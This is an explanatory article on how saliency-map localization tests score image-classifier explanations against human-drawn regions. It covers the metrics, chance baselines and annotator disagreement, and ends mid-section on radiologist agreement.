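# Do saliency-map localization scores based on human annotations show what an image classifier relies on?

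## What a localization test is and what it is used to claim

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "pneumonia". A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers meant to show how much each pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the image. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a classifier, and radiologists see them in AI tools that mark suspected nodules on scans.

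Saliency maps can be wrong, so people check them with localization tests, which compare a map with a region that someone has outlined on the image by hand, such as a box around an object or a radiologist's contour of a lesion. A map scores well if its strongest values fall inside the region. Researchers disagree about what a good score shows about the classifier, and much of the disagreement depends on how the maps are produced.

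### The classifier and its class score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN passes the image through a series of layers. Its convolutional layers produce feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where in the image some learned visual pattern occurs. The last layer combines this information into one number per class, the class score or logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

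$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

A saliency map of the logit may differ from a map of the probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise when the score for "cat" falls, even if the score for "dog" is unchanged.

People call such a classifier a "black box" to mean either that nobody can read its reasoning off its parameters or that the explanation method can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use the phrase both ways in *Why Should I Trust You?*. A hospital that trained its own network may not understand it, even though it can inspect every parameter. A hospital that rents the same network over the internet also can't use any explanation method that needs the network's internals.

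### How the main methods make a map

Occlusion is the simplest method to describe. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square and records the classifier's output. If the output drops, the covered patch mattered. The paper introduced this procedure to find out whether a model identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context. Many people now hope to learn the same thing from a localization score.

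Random masking hides many places at once. In the version of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the program draws a small grid of ones and zeros at random, enlarges it smoothly to roughly the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, so that some areas go dark. It does this $N$ times and reads off the class probability $f$ each time. The value of pixel $\lambda$ in the map is an average of those probabilities, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

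$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel scores high if the classifier's confidence tends to stay high when that pixel is visible.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, also hides parts of the image, but it first divides the image into superpixels, or contiguous patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of these patches, collects the classifier's outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present. Samples closer to the original image get more weight in the fit. Each patch's weight in the linear model becomes its value in the map, so the map cannot show detail finer than the patches. Recent work still uses this procedure, which *When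 Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes as a weighted regression over patches rather than over the image itself. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

Other methods use the network's internals. The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel measures how the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the plain gradient map as a local linear approximation of the classifier, and takes the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels as each pixel's value. Because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, it can be close to zero for a pixel whose complete removal would change the classifier's answer.

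Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The values sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, a property called completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. The map therefore explains a difference from the baseline the user chose.

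Grad-CAM, which the medical literature uses heavily, works at the level of feature maps instead of pixels. It extends class activation mapping (CAM), from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM applies to networks that pool each final feature map over the whole image and pass the result straight to the output layer. In such a network the logit is a weighted sum of feature maps, added up over all positions, so by swapping the order of the two sums one obtains a map whose values add up to the logit (leaving aside a constant bias term). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction on architecture by taking the weights from gradients:

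$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of a convolutional layer, and $Z$ is the number of positions in it. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of feature map $k$ on the class score. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only evidence in favour of the class. For VGG-16, a widely used CNN, the result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid that software stretches to the size of the image. One reason Selvaraju and colleagues give for including ReLU is that localization gets worse without it, so localization scores influenced the method's design and were also used to evaluate it.

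These methods often disagree about the same image. Wang and colleagues point out that calculation alone can't settle which map is right, because the classifier gives one output, the map has as many unknowns as the image has features, and infinitely many maps are consistent with that output. Axioms such as completeness narrow the choice but don't guarantee a useful map. A hand-drawn region is attractive because it provides an external right answer to compare the maps with.

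### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A classifier relies on an image region if its output depends on that region. A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it marks the regions the classifier relies on, and plausible to the degree that it marks what a person would expect to matter. The terms faithfulness and plausibility come from a wider discussion of explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Its example of a gap between them is a system trained on human-written reasons to explain a model's decisions. The system's reasons will sound right, but its training does not ensure that they reflect how the model decided.

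*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, notes that some models for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) rely on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the evidence the model is meant to use. A faithful map of such a model highlights the drain, so a radiologist finds the map implausible. The review rightly treats the opposite case as more worrying, where a map highlights the lesion but reflects little of what the model learned. That map looks the same as one that highlights the lesion because the model used it.

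The phrase "the model attends to the lesion" is ambiguous. In a transformer, a type of network that weights parts of its input against each other, "attention" means those internal weights. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) calls its saliency maps "attention maps", a term inspired by human vision, although its networks are ordinary CNNs without such weights. Readers of a heatmap usually take the phrase to mean that the model relies on the lesion, which is the meaning at issue in a localization test. Neither a large attention weight nor a bright spot on a map establishes that reliance by definition.

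### The test on one image

For example, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a car on a road as "car" with high probability, and Grad-CAM produces a map for the "car" logit. Separately, an annotator who knew nothing about the classifier has drawn a box to mark where the car is. An evaluator scores the map against this box, which is called the reference region.

A localization metric then turns the map and the box into a number. One common metric, the pointing game, records a hit if the highest point of the map lies inside the box and a miss otherwise. Others measure how much the bright part of the map overlaps the reference region. The evaluator averages the scores over many images. This average needs to be compared with a chance level, the score that a map with no information would get on the same images and regions, because a car that fills most of a photograph will contain the peak of almost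 any map.

If the peak lies on the car, the evaluator records a hit and takes it as a sign that the map is good, that the classifier is good, or both. If the peak lies on the road, the evaluator records a miss, even though the map may be correct. Petsiuk and colleagues use this example to point out that a classifier may have learned to recognize cars partly by the road under them, in which case a map that marks the road is correct about the classifier. They call localization "merely a proxy" and propose scoring a map by removing its highest-ranked pixels and measuring how fast the class probability falls. This is an annotation-free reference because it comes from intervening on the classifier's input, so no person has to judge where the evidence lies. Other annotation-free references come from how the image was constructed. Petsiuk and colleagues still report pointing-game results for completeness,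 so that readers can compare RISE with earlier methods.

### Two conclusions from one kind of score

Evaluators use localization scores to support two different claims. One is that a saliency method is better than its rivals. Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to make this comparison. They took a trained classifier, gave each saliency method the name of an object in the picture, and counted hits. On PASCAL VOC07, a public set of everyday photographs, the best variant of their own method scored 85.1% with the CNN GoogLeNet, against 80.8% for CAM and 79.3% for plain gradients. They noted that the game ignores whether the classifier gets the label right and compares only the "spatial selectiveness" of the maps. The scores are sound evidence of which method is better at finding objects, but they show which is better at explaining the classifier only if we assume that the classifier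 relies on the object.

The other claim is that a classifier uses the right part of an image, or the wrong one. Here people use the map to judge the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also do this informally. Their map for the tag "father" concentrates on the child in the picture, and they infer that the classifier may depend on a child being present to identify a father. When their map for "sink" marks a faucet, they attribute the miss to the two often occurring together. The pointing game counts that miss against the saliency method, but if their explanation is right, the map may have accurately shown what the classifier relied on.

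Selvaraju and colleagues offer a better-supported case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps gave the researchers the idea, but the case is persuasive mostly because of the composition of the data, the network's errors on female doctors and male nurses, and the effect of retraining.

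A saliency map supports conclusions about a classifier only if the map is faithful to the classifier. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues treat the localization and pointing results as evidence that the maps are interpretable, and they test faithfulness separately by comparing the maps with occlusion maps.

### Where the test came from and how people use it now

The test began as a way of finding objects. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradient maps as the starting point for separating an object from its background, without dedicated training for that task. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on 1.3 million labelled images, turned each class activation map into a box, and compared it with the box that people had drawn. Their best error rate was 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network whose training had included boxes. The human box was the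 right reference for this task because the goal was to locate the object. But Zhou and colleagues also described the map as showing the regions that the network uses to identify the class, and a good localization result can easily be mistaken for evidence of that. The pointing game, which followed in August 2016, removed the box-drawing step and tested only the map.

Localization tests are still in use. *XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied them to seven vision-language models, which learn from paired images and text and can score a chest X-ray against a phrase such as "pleural effusion" without training on that task. The benchmark pools seven datasets with 12,601 cases and 36 findings. It takes its maps from cross-attention (weights that link the text to parts of the image) or from text-image similarity, and scores them against regions marked by radiologists, using the pointing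 game and two overlap measures. The strongest model, CARZero, hit the region for an enlarged heart in 76% of cases and for a calcification in 26%.

Luo and colleagues conclude from results like these that current medical models "still rely on global context". Their evidence for this reliance is overlap scores and classification scores; they did not alter any X-rays to see whether the output changed. The conclusion may well be true, but a model that used the calcification would have produced the same low overlap score if its saliency map was poor.

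The localization test is not an agreed standard. The 2026 review for radiologists lists the pointing game among several proposed measures, cites scores of 0.30 to 0.41 for three methods on mammograms, and says that the field has no universally accepted measure. It also reports a survey of deep-learning studies in radiology from 2016 to early 2021. Of the 179 studies that included some form of explanation, only one formally measured the explanation's quality. Results can also depend heavily on how the score is calculated. In XBench, one model's average overlap score changes by 11.8 percentage points when the evaluator replaces a fixed brightness cutoff with the best one for the data, even though the maps are unchanged.

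## How the scores are computed and what chance alone achieves

Every localization metric compares a saliency map, which gives each pixel $i$ a value $S_i$, with a reference region $R$, the set of pixels inside a box or an outline. One metric uses a single pixel, another sums the values of all pixels, and others reduce the map to a shape before comparing it with the region, so they can rank the same saliency methods differently. In their usual form, the metrics also give some credit to a map that contains no information, depending on the region's size and location.

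### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a hit means that the map's highest pixel lies in $R$. The accuracy for one category of object is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues averaged this accuracy over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

They also widened every region by a tolerance margin of 15 pixels. Maps from class activation mapping (CAM) were only 7 pixels across on their shorter side, and stretching them to the size of the image can easily move the peak off a small object. The margin is fairer to coarse maps, but it makes the game easier for every method. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 20 by 20 box covers 0.8% of the area without the margin and 5% with it.

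The pointing game ignores everything in a map except its peak. *G-CAME* (2023) is a paper on explaining object detectors, programs that draw boxes around objects and name them. In its tests, maps from an older method called D-RISE had their peak inside the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of their total saliency was in the box. *CAMERAS* (2021) suggests that the crude maps of earlier methods influenced the game's design, and calls for metrics that account for finer detail. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) repeats an earlier complaint that the game is "too forgiving" and uses an extended version that counts every pixel above a threshold as a hit or a miss.

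The pointing game can also be too strict. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) shows a map for "horse" whose peak falls just outside the animal's outline. This counts as a miss, although 64.6% of the map's saliency is on the horse. In another example, the peak lies on a person and counts as a hit, although only 14.7% of the saliency is on the person.

### The share of saliency inside the region

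The energy-based pointing game, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaces the peak with a sum over the whole map. It is also known as relevance mass accuracy. The "energy" is simply the total of the saliency values, and the score is the fraction of it inside the region:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} S_i}{\sum_{i} S_i}$$

The energy score penalizes saliency outside the annotated region but ignores how saliency is distributed inside it. A map that marks one corner of the object can score as well as a map that covers the whole object. The formula also requires values that are zero or positive, so evaluators have to decide how to handle negative values. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which can change the score a great deal. Suppose a map on a 100 by 100 image has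 the value 1 throughout a 20 by 20 annotated box and 0.2 everywhere else. Its energy score is 400/(400 + 1,920), or 17%. Rescaling sets the background to 0 and raises the score to 100%. Many CAM-type maps already have a minimum of 0, so rescaling leaves their scores unchanged.

Published scores of this kind are hard to compare. *IS-CAM* (2020) tested six CAM methods with the network VGG-16 on 2,000 images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the scores ranged from 42.5% to 43.2%. The paper's own method came first on VGG-16, but three other methods beat it on a second network, ResNet-18, and one beat it on a third, SqueezeNet. On each network, all six methods scored within one percentage point of each other. Score-CAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced alongside the metric, scored 43.1% in *IS-CAM* and 51.1% in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation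 Mapping*, which used 1,000 ImageNet images. That gap of eight percentage points is much larger than the differences between methods within *IS-CAM*.

The Weighting Game uses almost the same formula, but Raatikainen and Rahtu replace the box with the object's outline to exclude the background in the box's corners. If an image contains several objects of the class, their outlines together form the region. Raatikainen and Rahtu then widen this region slightly by sliding a 9 by 9 pixel window over it, because an object's outer edges may also matter to the classification.

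The paper that introduced the Weighting Game compared it with the pointing game for six saliency methods and four networks, on photographs from COCO, a public set of everyday scenes. The two metrics mostly agreed on the order of the methods. The clearest exception was Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient map, on the network ResNet50. It came last of the six in the pointing game, with 25.9%, and third in the Weighting Game, with 24.5%. The scores of the CAM-type methods fell more between the two metrics, because the last layers of a CNN have a coarse grid and the methods' maps spread well beyond the object. Grad-CAM, for example, fell from 38.0% to 30.5%. On the other three networks, the two metrics ranked the methods in the same order, except for swaps between neighbours.

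The choice of network made more difference than the choice between these two metrics. In the Weighting Game, XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, tied for first on ResNet50 and came last on ViT-B/32, a transformer. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues report the same kind of instability in a benchmark of 11 saliency methods on three architectures, with ordinary photographs and ten medical datasets. A ranking from one network is therefore weak evidence about which method will localize best on another.

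### Overlap after a cutoff

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two shapes match. The evaluator rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, chooses a cutoff $\tau$, and keeps only the pixels above it. If $A_\tau$ is the set of pixels that remain, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap R|}{|A_\tau \cup R|}$$

where the vertical bars count pixels. The score is 1 if the two shapes coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Unlike the energy-based score, IoU penalizes a map for leaving part of the region dark. It ignores all differences in brightness among the pixels above the cutoff, and all differences among those below it.

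Weakly supervised localization uses IoU to mark each image as a pass or a fail. The classifier is "weakly supervised" because it learned from image labels alone, without boxes. The evaluator draws the tightest box around the pixels whose saliency values exceed a cutoff, and the image passes if the IoU of this box with the annotated box exceeds 0.5. The score for a dataset is the percentage of images that fail. Zhang and colleagues set the cutoff to a multiple of the map's average value and picked the best multiple for each saliency method on a separate set of images. The chosen multiples ranged from 0 to 5.

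The table shows how far these scores can diverge for three simple maps of a 100 by 100 image with one 20 by 20 box. Each map has nearly the same value throughout the area it marks and zero elsewhere. The pointing game here has no tolerance margin.

| What the map marks | Pointing game | Energy-based score | IoU | Found at IoU above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10 by 10 patch inside the box | Hit | 1.00 | 0.25 | No |
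| A 28 by 28 square around the box, with its peak in the middle | Hit | 0.51 | 0.51 | Yes |
| A 20 by 20 square 3 pixels to the right of the box, with its peak at the right edge | Miss | 0.85 | 0.74 | Yes |

The small patch gets the maximum score on the first two metrics but fails the last test because it covers only 100 of the 400 pixels in the box. The large square passes that test even though almost half of its saliency lies outside the box.

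Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal with real maps. Their method has a plain version and a contrastive version, which, for example, subtracts the map for "anything except an elephant" from the map for "elephant". In the pointing game on VOC07 with GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% and the plain version 79.3%. But in box localization on ImageNet with the same type of network, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of the images and the plain version on 38.7%. Their explanation is that the contrastive version usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, while maps score better on the box test if they cover all of it. If a classifier recognizes elephants by their heads, a map that marks only the head is correct but will often fail the box test.

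### What a map with no information would score

Suppose a map on the 100 by 100 image puts 40% of its saliency in the annotated box. Its energy-based score is 0.40 whatever the size of the box. A 20 by 20 box covers 4% of the image, so a uniform map, with the same value everywhere, would score 0.04, and the actual map does ten times better. A 60 by 60 box covers 36%, so a uniform map would score 0.36, and 0.40 is barely an improvement. With an 80 by 80 box, a uniform map would score 0.64, so the actual map would do worse than the uniform one, with most of its saliency outside the box.

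Uninformative maps also score higher on larger boxes under the other metrics. A randomly placed peak lands in the 20 by 20 box 4% of the time and in the 60 by 60 box 36% of the time. A map that marks the entire image has an IoU of 0.04 with the small box and 0.36 with the large one. If the object fills more than half of the image, a box around the whole image passes the test at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

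Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, a study of saliency maps for mammography classifiers, corrects for region size with a score called the energy lift. It compares the average saliency per pixel inside the region with the average outside and takes the logarithm to base 2 of the ratio:

$$\lambda_E = \log_2 \frac{E/|R|}{(1-E)/(|B|-|R|)}$$

Here $E$ is the energy-based score, $|R|$ is the number of pixels in the region, and $|B|$ is the number in the whole image. The unit is the bit. A uniform map scores 0 bits for a region of any size, and each additional bit means that the ratio doubles. For the map with 40% of its saliency in the box, the two box sizes now give very different results:

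$$\log_2\frac{0.4/400}{0.6/9600} = 4 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.4/3600}{0.6/6400} \approx 0.25 \text{ bits}$$

On average, a pixel inside the box has 16 times the saliency of a pixel outside it in the first case and about 1.2 times in the second.

Jaheen's version differs from this in two ways. First, it counts only pixels inside the breast, because including the empty film around it would lower the lesion's share of the image and therefore the chance level. The median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast. Second, Jaheen's version mixes 1% of a uniform map into each saliency map before computing the score, so a map with no saliency on the lesion scores about −6.7 bits, the lowest possible score, instead of minus infinity. This changes the 4 bits in the example to 3.98.

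The energy lift does not make large and small regions fully comparable because, as Jaheen notes, the highest possible score still rises as the region shrinks. With the 1% mixture, a map that puts all its saliency in the box would score about 11.3 bits for the 20 by 20 box and 8.1 bits for the 60 by 60 box. Jaheen therefore also adjusts for lesion area when comparing groups of patients.

Scores corrected for object size can still be inflated by object position. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a rule that always points at the centre of the image does well without using the image's content. Zhang and colleagues included this rule as a baseline, and it scored 69.5% on VOC07. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, scored lower, at 68.1%, with the smallest of their three networks. Their best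 score was 85.1%. Its margin of about 16 points over the centre rule is a better measure of what the maps contribute than the score itself.

Zhang and colleagues also reported results for a harder subset of images, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. The centre rule fell to 42.6% on this subset, and to 27.7% on the full set of COCO images, where objects are often small and off-centre. They gave no comparable baseline for the box test on ImageNet. The objects in that test take up much of their images, so a large central box would probably cover many of them.

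Medical images have even stronger regularities, because patients are positioned in a standard way and some abnormalities occur only in certain places. An evaluator can average the annotated regions from many earlier scans and use the resulting map of typical lesion locations as the "saliency map" for every new scan. This map doesn't depend on the classifier or the new scan. Jaheen says such a map can outscore trained classifiers, citing *The metric, not the model* (Bathineni and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper on coronary calcium, but gives no figures from it.

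For example, suppose that every lesion in a dataset occupies a 20 by 20 box somewhere in the central 40 by 40 square of a 100 by 100 image. A location map that marks the whole central square evenly puts 25% of its saliency in any such box. Its energy lift is about 3 bits, although it has no information about where the lesion is in each image. A saliency map that scores 4 bits on this dataset beats the uniform map by 4 bits but the location map by only about 1. To measure what the saliency maps add, an evaluator should compare them with the location map.

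This also affects how to read the chest X-ray results of Luo and colleagues, whose best model hit enlarged hearts far more often than calcifications. A heart is large and sits in nearly the same place on every X-ray, so a map that always pointed there would hit many enlarged hearts and few calcifications. Part of the gap may therefore be unrelated to how well the model detects either finding.

The Weighting Game does not correct for chance either. For objects that cover less than 10% of the image, Grad-CAM's score on ResNet50 drops from 30.5% to 11.9%, and the score of another variant, Ablation-CAM, drops from 21.1% to 4.7%. A uniform map would score at most about 10% on these objects, and less if most of them are much smaller than the limit. Grad-CAM is therefore probably above chance, but Ablation-CAM could be above or below it.

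### How the cutoff changes the ranking

For IoU-based metrics, the ranking of saliency methods can also depend on the cutoff. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured this effect with a CNN trained to separate melanomas from other skin lesions in close-up photographs. Aksoy produced maps for 500 test images with seven saliency methods and computed each map's IoU with the lesion's outline at 19 cutoffs between 0.05 and 0.95. Four of the methods are Integrated Gradients and variants of it. XRAI also builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

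| Method | IoU at cutoff 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
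| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a cutoff of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own score stays the same. LIME gives one value to each patch of similar pixels, and the constant score suggests that its maps in this study effectively had only two levels, so every cutoff kept the same region. The regions from the other methods shrink as the cutoff rises, and their scores fall below LIME's. An evaluator who reported only the result at 0.7 would therefore recommend LIME, even though three other methods score higher at 0.3.

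Changing the threshold does change the methods' ranks, but apart from LIME's rise the changes are small. The effect is much larger according to the paper's abstract, which has the choice of threshold altering rankings "by over 200 percentage points". That figure comes from comparing each method's IoU at one threshold with the area under its IoU curve, not from changes in rank. For plain Integrated Gradients, the area is 33% lower than the IoU at 0.3 and 203% higher than the IoU at 0.7, a difference of 236 percentage points. The method still ranks last of the seven at all three thresholds.

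Aksoy proposes to use the area under the curve as the score, so that nobody has to pick a cutoff:

$$\text{AUC-IoU} = \int_{0.05}^{0.95} \mathrm{IoU}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Because the cutoffs span a range of 0.9, a perfect map would score 0.9 instead of 1. For the same reason, LIME's area is exactly 10% below its constant IoU (0.9 × 0.1565 = 0.1409). The area avoids an arbitrary choice of one cutoff, but it gives every cutoff equal weight, which favours maps that keep the same shape from low cutoffs to high ones. A map that fades gradually from its peak covers only a few pixels at the high cutoffs and scores lower there, even if it is centred on the lesion. The two methods with the largest areas, XRAI and LIME, both assign values to whole patches of the image.

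Lesion size changes the ranking of the methods more than the cutoff does. Aksoy divided the images into three groups by lesion size. On small lesions, Blur Integrated Gradients came second with an area of 0.096 and Grad-CAM came sixth with 0.046. On large lesions, Grad-CAM rose to third with 0.171, while Blur Integrated Gradients stayed at 0.096 and fell to sixth. A comparison on mostly small lesions would therefore favour a different method from one on mostly large lesions.

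Some of the improvement on large lesions is due to chance. Each lesion in the large group covers at least 84,880 of the 589,824 pixels in its outline image, or 14.4%. A map that marked the whole image at every cutoff would have an IoU of at least 0.144 with each of these lesions, and an area under the curve of at least 0.13. Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.121 on them, Blur Integrated Gradients 0.096 and plain Integrated Gradients 0.087, so by this measure all three did worse than marking the whole image.

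## How the human reference depends on the annotator

Every localization metric uses a fixed reference region, but a different annotator, or the same annotator with different instructions, would draw a different region. This difference can change which saliency method scores highest.

Suppose two annotators outline the same lesion on a 100 by 100 image. Annotator A marks 400 pixels. Annotator B marks 600, including all of A's. The two regions share 400 pixels and together cover 600, so the annotators' IoU with each other is 400/600, or 0.67. Now take two saliency maps, one that evenly marks exactly A's region and one that evenly marks exactly B's:

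| | Reference drawn by A | Reference drawn by B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of the smaller map (A's region) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| IoU of the larger map (B's region) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Energy-based score of the smaller map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy-based score of the larger map | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The smaller map has the higher IoU if A drew the reference, and the larger map does if B drew it. The smaller map gets the full energy-based score with either reference, because all its saliency lies inside both regions. But high energy-based scores are easier to get with B's region, and saliency is also more likely to fall inside that region by chance.

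An evaluator with both outlines still has to combine them. Keeping only the pixels both annotators marked gives A's region, and keeping every pixel either one marked gives B's. If the reference is graded, with 1 on the 400 shared pixels and 0.5 on the 200 that only B marked, the two maps tie, because each differs from the reference by 0.5 on those 200 pixels. No rule is right in general, because B may have been careless or may have included a faint margin that A overlooked.

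Agreement between annotators also helps in interpreting a score. If B is a competent reader and scores only 0.67 against A, a map that scores 0.67 against A matches A as well as B does. Saporta and colleagues compare maps with radiologists in this way in their chest X-ray benchmark.

### Boxes, outlines and parts

Part of the difference between references comes from their shape. If an elliptical lesion's axes are parallel to the sides of its tightest bounding box, the lesion fills π/4, or about 79%, of the box. A saliency map that matches the lesion perfectly therefore gets an IoU of only 0.79 with the box.

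The difference is larger when the classifier needs only part of the object, as with the elephant recognized by its head, because boxes and outlines normally cover the whole object. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a paper by Somani and Prasad from a 2025 workshop at the computer-vision conference ICCV, examined how this affects people who train segmentation programs on saliency maps to save the work of drawing masks by hand. They made maps for the CNN ResNet-50 with nine saliency methods and compared them with object masks on photographs of birds, everyday scenes and underwater scenes. On the everyday scenes, from PASCAL VOC, the average IoU ranged from 0.40 for two of the methods to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. A typical map for "bird" marked the beak or the belly and left the rest of the animal dark.

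A map of the belly can still be faithful to the classifier, so Somani and Prasad do not conclude that such maps are wrong. They combined several maps, used the result only as a hint, and let SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation program, complete the outlines. This gave an average IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 79.4% for a network trained on full hand-drawn masks. The maps evidently contained enough information to find the objects, even where they did not show how far the objects extended.

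Grad-CAM's coverage of the objects in PASCAL VOC is 50 to 60% in the paper's text, but its average IoU in the results table is 0.70. IoU cannot exceed the share of the object that a map covers, so the two numbers cannot describe the same maps, masks and cutoff. The coverage figure uses SAM2's masks as the reference, which may explain some of the gap. Using SAM2 also means that a program can take the annotator's place. But its masks still only record where the object is, so they have the same limitation as a person's outline.

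### What evaluators ask annotators to mark

An evaluator can ask people which parts of a picture show what the object is, rather than where it is. ClickMe, an online game by Linsley and colleagues, collects these judgments on a large scale. Players highlight the parts of ImageNet photographs they think are most informative, to teach a "virtual student" (a neural network) to recognize the objects. Averaging over many players gives a graded importance map. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), these maps mostly stay on the object, as a mask does, but put more weight on its front or face.

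In a photograph of a dog, the object mask covers the whole dog, while the ClickMe map will probably concentrate on the head. If a classifier recognizes the dog by the fur on its back, a faithful saliency map highlights that fur. This map scores a hit in the pointing game because the fur is inside the mask, but it scores poorly against the ClickMe map. The two references differ because the annotators answered different questions, neither of which was about the classifier.

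Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, built a similar reference without a game. For each image, ten paid online workers drew a loop around the areas that best explained the target object. Pixels chosen by more workers have higher values in the combined mask. The set has 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. The workers tended to choose faces in images of animals.

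Mohseni and colleagues then deleted everything outside the object's exact outline, to remove pixels that workers had accidentally included. This made the masks cleaner, but it also removed any background that workers had included on purpose. If some workers thought that the rails helped to identify a train, the final mask still leaves the rails out, and a saliency map that marks them is always penalized for it.

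Mohseni and colleagues tested how much the question mattered by scoring Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs against both the workers' masks and plain object masks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, so maps that scored well against one reference mostly scored well against the other, although the scores themselves differed significantly. This is evidence that it sometimes matters little whether annotators mark the whole object or the telling part. However, the evidence comes from only two kinds of animal, one network and one saliency method, and the deletion step had already forced both references into the same outline.

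A third option is to record where people look. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2021) combines radiologists' eye movements on chest X-rays with their reports and with ellipses they placed by hand over the abnormalities. An ellipse and a gaze recording from the same radiologist can differ greatly. The ellipse marks where the radiologist concluded there was an abnormality, while the gaze recording also includes places the radiologist checked and found normal, and may include only a glance at a large, obvious abnormality. A classifier's map could therefore match the gaze well by covering all the places where disease usually occurs.

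Some evidence from ordinary photographs suggests that the parts of an image people look at differ from the parts they judge important. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced Clicktionary, the forerunner of ClickMe, and compared its importance maps with maps of what people find visually salient in the same pictures. It found at best a weak association. The paper infers that the importance maps reflect brain mechanisms partly distinct from those that guide attention and eye movements.

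### How far radiologists agree

Medical references have a further difficulty, which is that annotators may disagree about whether there is anything to mark. Studies usually report agreement between two readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

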